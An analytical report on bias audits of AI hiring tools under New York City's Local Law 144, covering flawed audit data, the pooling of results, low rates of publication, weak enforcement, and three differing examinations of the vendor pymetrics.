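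Some of the test data had little or no connection with the tool. In a 2024 audit by the vendor Landed and the auditor Conductor AI, the applicants' scores came from `random.uniform`, a Python function that returns random numbers. Suppose an auditor creates 1,000 imaginary men and 1,000 imaginary women and gives each a random score between 0 and 100. About half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1. The ratio would be close to 1 even if the tool rejected every woman, because the tool never scored anybody. In another audit of HackerRank's image analysis system, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

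Historical data show a tool's actual results, but pooling data from several employers can hide the results at any one of them. Suppose a small employer's tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. A larger employer uses the same tool with different settings and advances 2,000 of 4,000 men and 2,080 of 4,000 women. Together they advance 50% of men and 48.6% of women, so both can publish a pooled ratio of 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

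The Barcelona study found a similar effect in real data. Women were 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, the ratio was 0.786. *Applied and Filtered* oversimplifies in arguing that an audit of the New York type would have missed this, because such an audit measures the stage at which the tool is used, which could be shortlisting. However, the rules would have let the auditor combine jobs at all salary levels, which might have hidden the gap.

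Different employers also posted identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call silent duplicates. They looked for entries with the same tool, group, number of applications, ratio and dates. In 2023 the drug company Pfizer and the clothing retailer Burlington posted matching results by sex for HireVue tools, though Burlington's report concerned interns and new graduates. Reports from the airline JetBlue and the bank Citizens also seemed to share analyses with these two. DCI Consulting Group carried out every audit with duplicates, and all but one of those audits covered HireVue tools. Pooling data from several employers would explain the matches and is legal, but Gerchick and colleagues could not confirm the cause. An applicant who reads Pfizer's figures may therefore learn very little about hiring at Pfizer.

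Many of the same reports contained impact ratios above 1, which the city's definition rules out because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Such ratios appeared in 54% of all audits, mostly DCI's audits of HireVue tools for these four employers. DCI's method of combining data sometimes made a group with a lower rate the baseline, which raises every ratio in the table.

DCI's reports each contain many audits, so these four employers account for more than a quarter of the 116. The 53% with a low ratio is a share of published results, many of them related, so it is a poor estimate of the share of hiring tools that have a problem.

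Other gaps make even a careful audit difficult to use. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits, the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, or the auditor in 3.4%. In some tables the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Comparing years rarely helped, because only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. Without a version number for the tool, a changed ratio could mean the vendor had altered the software or different people had applied.

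### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rates each group could have had to find out how much the missing data could matter.

Take a group a with a_app known applicants, of whom the tool selected a_sel, and suppose that x further applicants are of unknown race or sex. The group's true rate would be lowest if all x belonged to it and the tool had rejected them all. The number selected would stay the same while the number of applicants grew by x. The rate would be highest if all x belonged to the group and the tool had selected them all, which adds x to both numbers. Therefore:

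a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

Dividing both limits by the published rate of the top group gives limits for the impact ratio.

One published audit covers AI Ranking, a feature of Gem's recruiting software that uses a large language model to score résumés against criteria a recruiter sets. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024), which the software company Okta has posted on its recruitment site, gives a scoring rate of 0.502 for 7,903 men and 0.465 for 3,946 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.927. Another 4,097 applicants were of unknown gender.

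About 1,835 of the known women scored above the median (0.465 × 3,946). If all 4,097 unknown applicants were women with low scores, the women's rate would be 1,835 / 8,043 = 0.228. If all were women with high scores, it would be 5,932 / 8,043 = 0.738. Dividing by the men's 0.502 gives a ratio anywhere from 0.45 to 1.47. Milder assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 4,097 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
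|---|---|---|
| All are women | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| One-third are women, as among known applicants | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| One-third are women, and both sexes score like the known applicants | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the assumption in the first row, and 28% under the assumption in the second. Even the 28% is pessimistic because, although the missing applicants are assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the calculation still allows for the tool having rejected every missing member of the group in question.

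The worst case is very unlikely. It requires that everyone who left the question blank belonged to one group and that the tool rejected all of them. It also cannot hold for every group at once, since the same 4,097 people cannot all be women and all be men. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic and present the limits as a demonstration. But they also read earlier research as suggesting that applicants with missing demographic data are unlikely to resemble those with known data. For instance, people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question about race blank.

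For small groups, a few missing demographic records can make the impact ratio meaningless. If an audit includes ten Native Hawaiian applicants and 100 people of unknown race, almost any ratio is possible. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown race. If the tool selected them at about the same rate as everyone else, readers could rule out the extreme cases.

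### Three audits in detail

The accounting firm PwC (2026) had an audit done in May 2026 of a tool that it planned to introduce in June. The audit of Eightfold's Matching Model is on the website of the trading firm Jump Trading and comes from the vendor, whose software scores how well a candidate's skills and experience fit a job. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers applications to Eightfold's customers from January 2023 to December 2024. Neither audit has a ratio below 0.8, and nor does Gem's:

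| Tool | Lower ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Applicants or applications of unknown sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC's tool | 0.97 (women) | 0.81 (Asian) | Number not given |
| Eightfold's Matching Model | 0.93 (men) | 0.96 (Asian) | 53.2 million of 74.7 million |
| Gem's AI Ranking | 0.93 (women) | 0.87 (Black) | 4,097 of 15,946 |

PwC's audit has the largest racial gap of the three. Of 41,715 applications from Asian candidates, 70.3% passed, compared with 86.2% of 24,464 from white candidates, so applications from Asian candidates were more than twice as likely to fail. The ratio of the pass rates, 0.81, is just above the threshold and would have fallen below it if about 540 fewer Asian candidates' applications had passed. At the white candidates' rate, about 6,600 more would have passed. The z-test gives a value of about 46, so chance cannot explain the gap.

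These figures do not establish discrimination. Asian and white candidates may have applied for different jobs or differed in a qualification PwC requires, and a single pooled table cannot separate these causes. The figures also may not describe the new tool at all. PwC calls its data "historic", but the tool was not yet in use, and the city's rules use the term "historical data" only for records of a tool's actual use. The firm does not say whether the tool or its earlier process decided which applications passed. It also left out applications flagged for manual review, does not name its auditor, and reserves the right to argue that the law does not cover the tool.

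The Eightfold audit is far larger, but about 71% of the applications lacked the candidate's gender and 79% lacked race. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. The published rates of 0.599 for men and 0.624 for women give men a ratio of 0.96, but the table lists 0.932. A note says 50.9 million applications lacked gender, race or both, which is fewer than the 53.2 million reported as lacking gender. This is impossible if both counts describe the same applications.

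Every group in the audit has a scoring rate of about 0.6 or higher, though no more than half of any sample can score above its own median. The median may have been calculated from all 74.7 million applications, including those of unknown gender. In that case, at most 46% of the applications of unknown gender can have scored above the median, compared with 61% of the others, and applicants of unknown gender would differ markedly from the rest. Alternatively, the calculation may have counted scores equal to the median. Eightfold's scores run from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, so many would be tied. The choice of method affects the ratios, but it is unclear from the published summary which was used.

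The Gem audit is the most relevant to language-model screening. The gap between men and women looks small, but with nearly 12,000 applicants it is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.8). BABL AI required a significance test only for tools that select applicants, and this tool scores them. The lowest published ratio is 0.834, for Black men compared with Asian men, whose scoring rate was 0.509. Women of two or more races had a higher rate, 0.536, but there were only 97 of them, so the 2% rule allowed the auditor to leave them out. Compared with their rate, the ratio for Black men would be 0.79. The auditor also omitted the ratio for the 124 Black women under this rule, but their published rate implies a ratio of 0.89.

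The data for Gem go back to December 2018, before employers could buy screeners of this kind, so the model must have scored at least some of the résumés retroactively. Gem also tested its model with the default weights for its criteria, although recruiters can change both the weights and the criteria. Eightfold likewise tested its model without the adjustments customers can make for a particular job. An employer that writes its own instructions for a language model is in effect using a screener that the vendor's audit did not cover.

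In June 2026 the same auditor completed a report on Eightfold's AI Interviewer, which uses a language model to conduct screening interviews. The test used synthetic interviews in which the candidate's name was the only sign of race or sex. Such a test can show whether the model treats a name associated with Black applicants differently from one associated with white applicants, but not whether it gives lower marks for an accent, a dialect or a way of telling a story that is more common in one group. In BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), the lead auditor warns that real interviews may differ from the synthetic ones and that readers should interpret the conclusions accordingly.

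### What it means to pass

Eightfold announced the result of that audit on its web page *Responsible AI* (2026) with the words "Three sections audited. Three passing opinions". The company also says there that it went beyond the law by testing for age. Vendors commonly present an audit as a test that their product has passed, even though the city sets no passing mark.

In the 2025 audit of Eightfold's Matching Model, BABL AI gave a "PASS" for disparate impact, governance, risk assessment and overall. Under its criteria, passing on disparate impact required only that Eightfold describe its data and method, calculate the required figures accurately, and justify any ratio below 0.8. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could pass if the auditor accepted the explanation. Eightfold conducted the tests itself, and BABL AI reviewed documents, interviewed employees and inspected samples of the data. BABL AI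 stated in the report that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". Like a financial audit, the review checked whether the company had followed a procedure. The disparate-impact section passed even though its table gave the wrong ratio for men.

Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm with a failing result. They also describe an audit of the recruiting company Beamery that used only test data and came with a green, yellow and red dashboard. Every result was green, meaning "clear". Another vendor, Sense, wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version appeared to omit the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to set guidelines for how auditors reach such verdicts, and to require that the guidelines be published with each audit, so that the verdicts have a fixed meaning.

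Applicants receive similar assurances. *Understanding Your Assessment*, a pymetrics guide on the bank Standard Chartered's website, states that the yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". Under New York's law, the employer rather than the tool complies, by having the audit done, publishing the summary and notifying applicants. An employer can do all of this with a tool whose impact ratio is 0.33.

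## How many employers publish audits, and who checks them

New York City keeps no register of bias audits, so Cornell University students working on the study *Null Compliance* searched employers' websites for them in the autumn of 2023. They found audits at about one employer in twenty. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and the city has rarely questioned those decisions.

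### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues compiled a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers found in a pilot search that summer. They removed businesses far from New York, which left 511, and drew 391 of these at random. Over two weeks, 155 students looked through the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked every document the students recorded. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which produced two more audits.

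| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer that uses a covered tool must publish an audit and notify applicants, but only 11 employers had visibly done both. The count of notices is probably too low because employers may send them directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for any jobs.

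The 5% figure for audits, however, is probably too high for ordinary employers. The 511 employers on the list included 14 whose audits the pilot search had already found, and a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. In that case, the students found audits at seven of the other 380 employers, or just under 2%. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and use of these tools may differ in shops, warehouses and restaurants.

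Even the published audits were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer, and only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audits were audits. Employers often placed audits among privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports. This matters because the law relies partly on applicants to put pressure on employers by reading the results and avoiding companies whose tools look unfair. An applicant who finds a notice can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

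### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call this a breach. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may:

- use no automated tool;
- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
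- have notified applicants by email or post;
- have put the documents where nobody finds them.

Some of these are lawful and others are not. The third is lawful only if the employer has read the law correctly, and nobody outside the company has the information to judge that.

As a result, researchers can't calculate a compliance rate. The students found that 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city had published an audit. The rate could be anywhere between about 5%, if the law covered all 267 employers, and 100%, if it covered only those 14. Some of the 14 may not belong in the calculation, since one employer in the study published an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not an AEDT.

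Only 26 employers replied to Consumer Reports' emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said that, to comply with the law, it did not use automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* likewise reports that some employers have avoided the tools altogether. The law may therefore have changed how some companies hire without leading them to publish audits.

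### How the definition became narrower

According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools. The law as passed covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define those words. The news site CIO Dive reports that the department published a draft rule in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and held a second hearing in January 2023 before settling the final text that spring.

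The research institute Data & Society asked for the draft rule to protect more of the people whom algorithms screen, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union argued in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law itself "falls far short of providing comprehensive protections". But the final rule generally exempts a tool that does not outweigh the employer's other criteria.

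Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40% and gives an interview and a manager's review 30% each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, because only there does the software's score outweigh each of the other criteria. An applicant who gets 20 out of 100 from the software and 80 from both the interviewer and the manager would total 56 at the first employer and 60 at the second. If both require 65, both reject her because of the software's score.

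Employers can also fall outside the law by giving people the main role in hiring decisions. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes this as a lawful loophole, since an employer whose managers play the predominant role can properly say that the law does not cover it. It is hard to establish how much those managers really decide. For example, a recruiter who reads only the first 50 applications on a list ranked by software can say that a person chose everyone who got an interview, even though the software determined which applications the recruiter read.

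Some employers in the Cornell study told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. Wright and colleagues point out that this does not by itself exempt them, since the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other criterion. But employers do not have to publish how much weight they give each criterion, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's interpretation of it.

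### Reasons not to publish

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on a single continuing violation at $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit that relies on a published audit can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that withholding a bad audit is the smaller risk, especially if the city seldom checks.

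This may be why some employers paid for audits and then declined to post them, as auditing firms told Groves and colleagues in the 2024 companion study. *Null Compliance* relays these accounts without saying how many employers did this. At the time, the EEOC could also have used a published audit as a lead. It has since stopped investigating on the basis of disparate impact, so the remaining threat comes mostly from private lawsuits and state agencies.

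Selective publication can make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 30 of the 50 employers without such a ratio publish their audits, but only five of the other 50 do, the public sees 35 audits. Five of them, or 14%, contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all the audits.

Nobody knows the real publication rates. They can't be as lopsided as this, since about half of the 116 audits researchers had found by late 2024 contained a low ratio. Tools without published audits aren't necessarily worse than those with them, because an employer that stays outside the law by giving its managers real authority may be using software that affects applicants less. Without knowing which audits are missing, researchers can't tell whether the law has made hiring tools fairer.

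### The state checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the state's auditors reviewed the same 32, they found at least 17 potential cases.

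Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. The 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and one company may account for several. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller found that DCWP neither used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had complied, although both were available.

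DCWP chose the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. Its review could therefore find badly executed audits, but not employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find employers of that kind. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its web page on the law, invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a posted summary or notice. But applicants who received no notice usually won't know there was a tool to complain about.

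Some people who tried to complain may not have reached DCWP. State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report that the volume of complaints was "extremely low" and that the department had not looked into why.

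In June 2025, six months before the Comptroller's report, DCWP Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the agency had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to enforce the law. These limits are a fair explanation for weak enforcement, but they also mean that the agency could not infer from the lack of complaints that employers were complying.

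DCWP's reply to the Comptroller has the same weakness. The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to work mainly from complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, proper tracking of complaints, help from the technology office, and more thorough reviews of audits, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It would not study why so few people complain or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had identified, though it might look at some.

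Sources disagree on whether DCWP could do more under the current law. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely uses that power. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could start by asking large employers without a published audit which tools they use and how much weight they give them.

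### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since gained a more combative leader and more money. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. He told the City Council in March that DCWP had conducted 1,230 investigations the previous year and secured $47.5 million for consumers and workers (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). By May, the department had an authorised staff of 561, the highest in its history, but only 409 of those posts were filled.

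On both occasions Levine listed many enforcement actions, including ones against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a solar company and a used-car dealer. The list also included actions against three employment agencies for charging job seekers illegal advance fees. Levine did not mention Local Law 144 either time.

The department does not appear to have announced any penalty, lawsuit or settlement under the law in 2026. In August, its web page listed no change to the rule and still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023. The City Council has passed a related measure, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and a report on how such tools affect employees.

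This could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The firm also notes that the agency now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations, which might supply some of the expertise Mayuga said was missing. But law firms earn money by preparing clients for enforcement, and DLA Piper was already telling employers in January to expect a stringent new phase.

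### Attempts to change the law

Two bills in the New York State Legislature, S7623 in the Senate and A9315 in the Assembly, would have closed the gap in the definition. According to Fisher Phillips, they would have required a yearly bias audit and a notice to applicants whenever software helped people make an employment decision, even if its output did not carry the most weight. The employer in the earlier example that gave the software one-third of the weight would have needed an audit.

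The bills would also have let applicants and employees sue both the employer and the company that developed or sold the tool. Enforcement would have depended less on a city agency, and it would have reached vendors, which have no duties under New York City's law.

Both bills were pending in March 2024, but neither appears to have become law. Unpassed bills lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended that December, so supporters would have had to reintroduce them. Illinois has taken a different approach by amending its Human Rights Act. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the amendments, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice.

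## One hiring vendor examined three times, with different results

Vendors of hiring software rarely disclose how it works. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* sampled 18 of them and found few details of their methods. pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, has been more open than most. In 2020 it let a university team inspect its code. Its own researchers later published results for 60 of its models, and it also gave four years of records to a second university team.

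The code auditors and the company's researchers both concluded that the models met the four-fifths rule. The team with the records reported in 2026 that about one in ten of the jobs it could test breached the rule for Black applicants. These findings are compatible because each team measured something different.

### How pymetrics built and adjusted its models

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics built its screening models as of 2020. If a bank wanted to screen applicants for analyst jobs, for example, a pymetrics employee would ask the bank what the job involved and how it judged performance. Between 50 and 100 of the bank's best analysts would then play the games, which have no winning score, and pymetrics would train a model to distinguish their gameplay from that of a comparison group chosen to resemble likely applicants.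 The model was a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary that best divides two sets of data points. In the code that Wilson and colleagues examined, the model could use 64 measures.

A model trained this way can pick up any trait typical of the bank's current staff, including those unrelated to the work. pymetrics therefore tested each model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. It balanced the group so that each demographic category had an equal share.

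The bank's first model might recommend 50% of the white players in the bias group and 38% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.76. The software would then try other combinations of the 64 measures. Dropping one on which the two groups differ might change the rates to 50% and 42%, a ratio of 0.84, and make the model slightly less accurate. pymetrics deployed the most accurate model that had a ratio of at least 0.8 at two cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If no model qualified, it asked the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, and if that failed, it deployed nothing.

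In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) calls this "proactively" debiasing each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules, and compares an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car. But a good ratio in the bias group does not guarantee a good ratio among the bank's real applicants, because the bias group is past players from many countries and occupations, while the applicants all want to be analysts at that bank. The company said it also checked deployed models against real applicants every year and replaced any that failed.

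### An audit of the code

pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University in March 2020, and a team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson did the work that summer. The company supplied a blank template and the files from seven client projects. It picked five of the seven at random itself and added one because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, so most of the testing concerned a single project.

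The team found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. Next it tried to deceive the system, as a dishonest client might. Such a client could submit data on employees from only one demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 employees. None of the team's manipulated data got a biased model past the test. The software either found a compliant model or stopped.

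However, the software did not prevent a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which Wilson and colleagues considered a reasonable safeguard.

The team also looked at how pymetrics handled players who had skipped part of a game. Pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Gaps were more common in some racial groups than in others, and the groups often played differently, so the median suited some players better than others. More accurate methods barely changed the ratios. The model the team tested still met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would set the cutoff at the 90th.

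Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their audit had many exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games measure anything useful for a job, or how the yearly checks on deployed models worked. They also could not directly establish whether the bias group resembled real applicants. They confirmed that pymetrics tested its models for bias before deployment, but did not look at outcomes once the models were in use.

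On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues cite this audit as an example of earlier work that found little adverse impact because it studied the vendor's data as a whole. That is not quite fair, because the auditors did not analyse real applicants' outcomes, either pooled or job by job.

### The company's own averages

pymetrics's researchers did analyse real applicants, in an article published in 2023. It covers 60 models, built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020, which scored about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The article gives no ratio for Asian candidates.

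The researchers argued that critics of hiring algorithms should compare them with the standardised tests that large employers were using long before machine learning. Many of those tests have a far greater adverse impact. On traditional intelligence tests, the average scores of Black and white test-takers typically differ by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer sets the cutoff at the white average, 50% of white applicants pass but about 16% of Black applicants do, a ratio of 0.32. An employer that replaced such a test with games with a ratio of 0.93 would reject far fewer Black applicants.

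This is a good argument for preferring the games to an intelligence test. It does not establish that each client's model met the four-fifths rule, and the company's own figures suggest that some did not. Across 52 models, the ratios for Black candidates averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about 10% of them, or five models, would be below 0.8. This estimate is rough, because the company gave more weight to models with more minority candidates and because chance accounts for some of the spread. Still, the spread was a reason to check the results for individual jobs.

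Bommasani and colleagues write that the company reported only aggregate results. Its researchers calculated a ratio for each model but published only averages, overall and by type of job.

### Four million applications, job by job

The data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it could not edit or veto the findings.

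The team first pooled all the applications and then tested each job separately. The counts of jobs with adverse impact are those left after the correction for multiple tests:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Jobs tested | Jobs with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
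| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

An auditor who pooled all the data, as New York's rules allow, would have found nothing alarming. Even when these four racial groups were divided by sex, selection rates ranged from 51.9% for Asian women to 58.3% for white men, a ratio of 0.89.

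The 10.6% is a share of the 772 jobs that had enough Black applicants to test. The team required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, so it could not test for adverse impact on Black applicants in more than half of the 1,746 jobs. The jobs that failed tended to be popular, which is why they made up a tenth of the jobs tested but drew a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

Most of these disparities were large. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 jobs, and 11,513 more of those applications would have gone forward if the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group's. The average gap was about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 out of 115,317 applications, or about 25 percentage points.

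In all, 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one job with adverse impact on their group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% and 15% because it presents the shares of applications as shares of applicants.

The results varied by occupation. These are the figures for Black applicants:

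| Occupation | Jobs tested | Jobs with adverse impact | Overall impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 8 (16.7%) | 0.81 |
| Management | 34 | 5 (14.7%) | 0.87 |
| Business and finance | 115 | 16 (13.9%) | 0.83 |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 3 (7.3%) | 0.83 |
| Sales | 64 | 2 (3.1%) | 0.94 |
| Other classified jobs, including warehouse work | 26 | 0 | 0.84 |

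Every overall ratio in the table is above 0.8, so combining jobs hid the failures even within a single occupation. Among occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is based on eight jobs. More than half of the jobs tested had no occupational code.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare. The team found it against women in 17 jobs and against men in one. It was more common for the combinations of race and sex that Wilson and colleagues had agreed to leave out. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to jobs with adverse impact on Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the top group's rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

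### Why tested models could still fail

Every standard pymetrics model was supposed to have a ratio of at least 0.8 before use. The failures most likely occurred because applicants for a particular job differed from the bias group. The data contain only 555 models for 1,746 positions, so one model often served several jobs and could pass for one and fail for another. The company also customised some models, and Wilson and colleagues made no claims about those.

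The yearly checks should have caught persistent failures. Some of the 82 jobs may have used models that pymetrics later replaced. In that case the checks worked, but too late for the people who had already applied. The published results do not show which models were replaced and which stayed in use.

Other gaps in the data limit what the results show about discrimination. Only 40.2% of applicants had stated their race, whereas pymetrics had told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Part of the difference may be because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown or test jobs where too few applicants had stated theirs. The share of jobs that failed could be too high or too low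 if people who state their race perform differently from those who do not.

The team also had no independent measure of how well the models predicted performance, so it could not say which of the low ratios an employer could justify. The test is American, and a low ratio for a job in London is not evidence of a breach of Title VII, but the applicants came from all over the world. London was their most common city, and only 16% gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave none.

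The records also concern games and end in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The figure of 10.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often a language model that reads résumés would fail the same test. The problem with pooling, however, comes from the arithmetic and would affect an audit of any tool.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for each:

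| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 | 500 | 0.71 (white) |
| Finance | 300 | 500 | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Each job's model fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled figures show no disparity because the two gaps cancel out. The warehouse model's higher selection rate for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

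Sarah Bana, a co-author, used a similar illustration in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) and said it was roughly the pattern the team had found. The published figures only partly support this. Finance jobs often showed adverse impact on Black applicants, but only four jobs of any kind showed it on white applicants, and none of those was in the category that includes warehouse work. Smaller gaps in favour of Black applicants may have offset some of the gaps against them, but most of the masking probably came from dilution.

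Pooling jobs can hide a gap in one of them even if no other job has a gap in the opposite direction. Imagine ten jobs, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. In nine of them, the model recommends 55% of both groups. In the tenth, it recommends 55% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.55. Over all ten jobs, the rates are 55% and 52.5%, and the pooled ratio is 0.95. The more jobs a vendor pools, the less a gap in one job affects the result.

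Bommasani and colleagues think New York's rules encourage this. In the city's worked example, a vendor gives an auditor data "collected from multiple employers", and the auditor calculates a single set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues read the example as an instruction to merge all the data, regardless of job or even employer. The guidance does not address whether a ratio should describe a job or a whole client base. They recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, as under the 1978 Guidelines.

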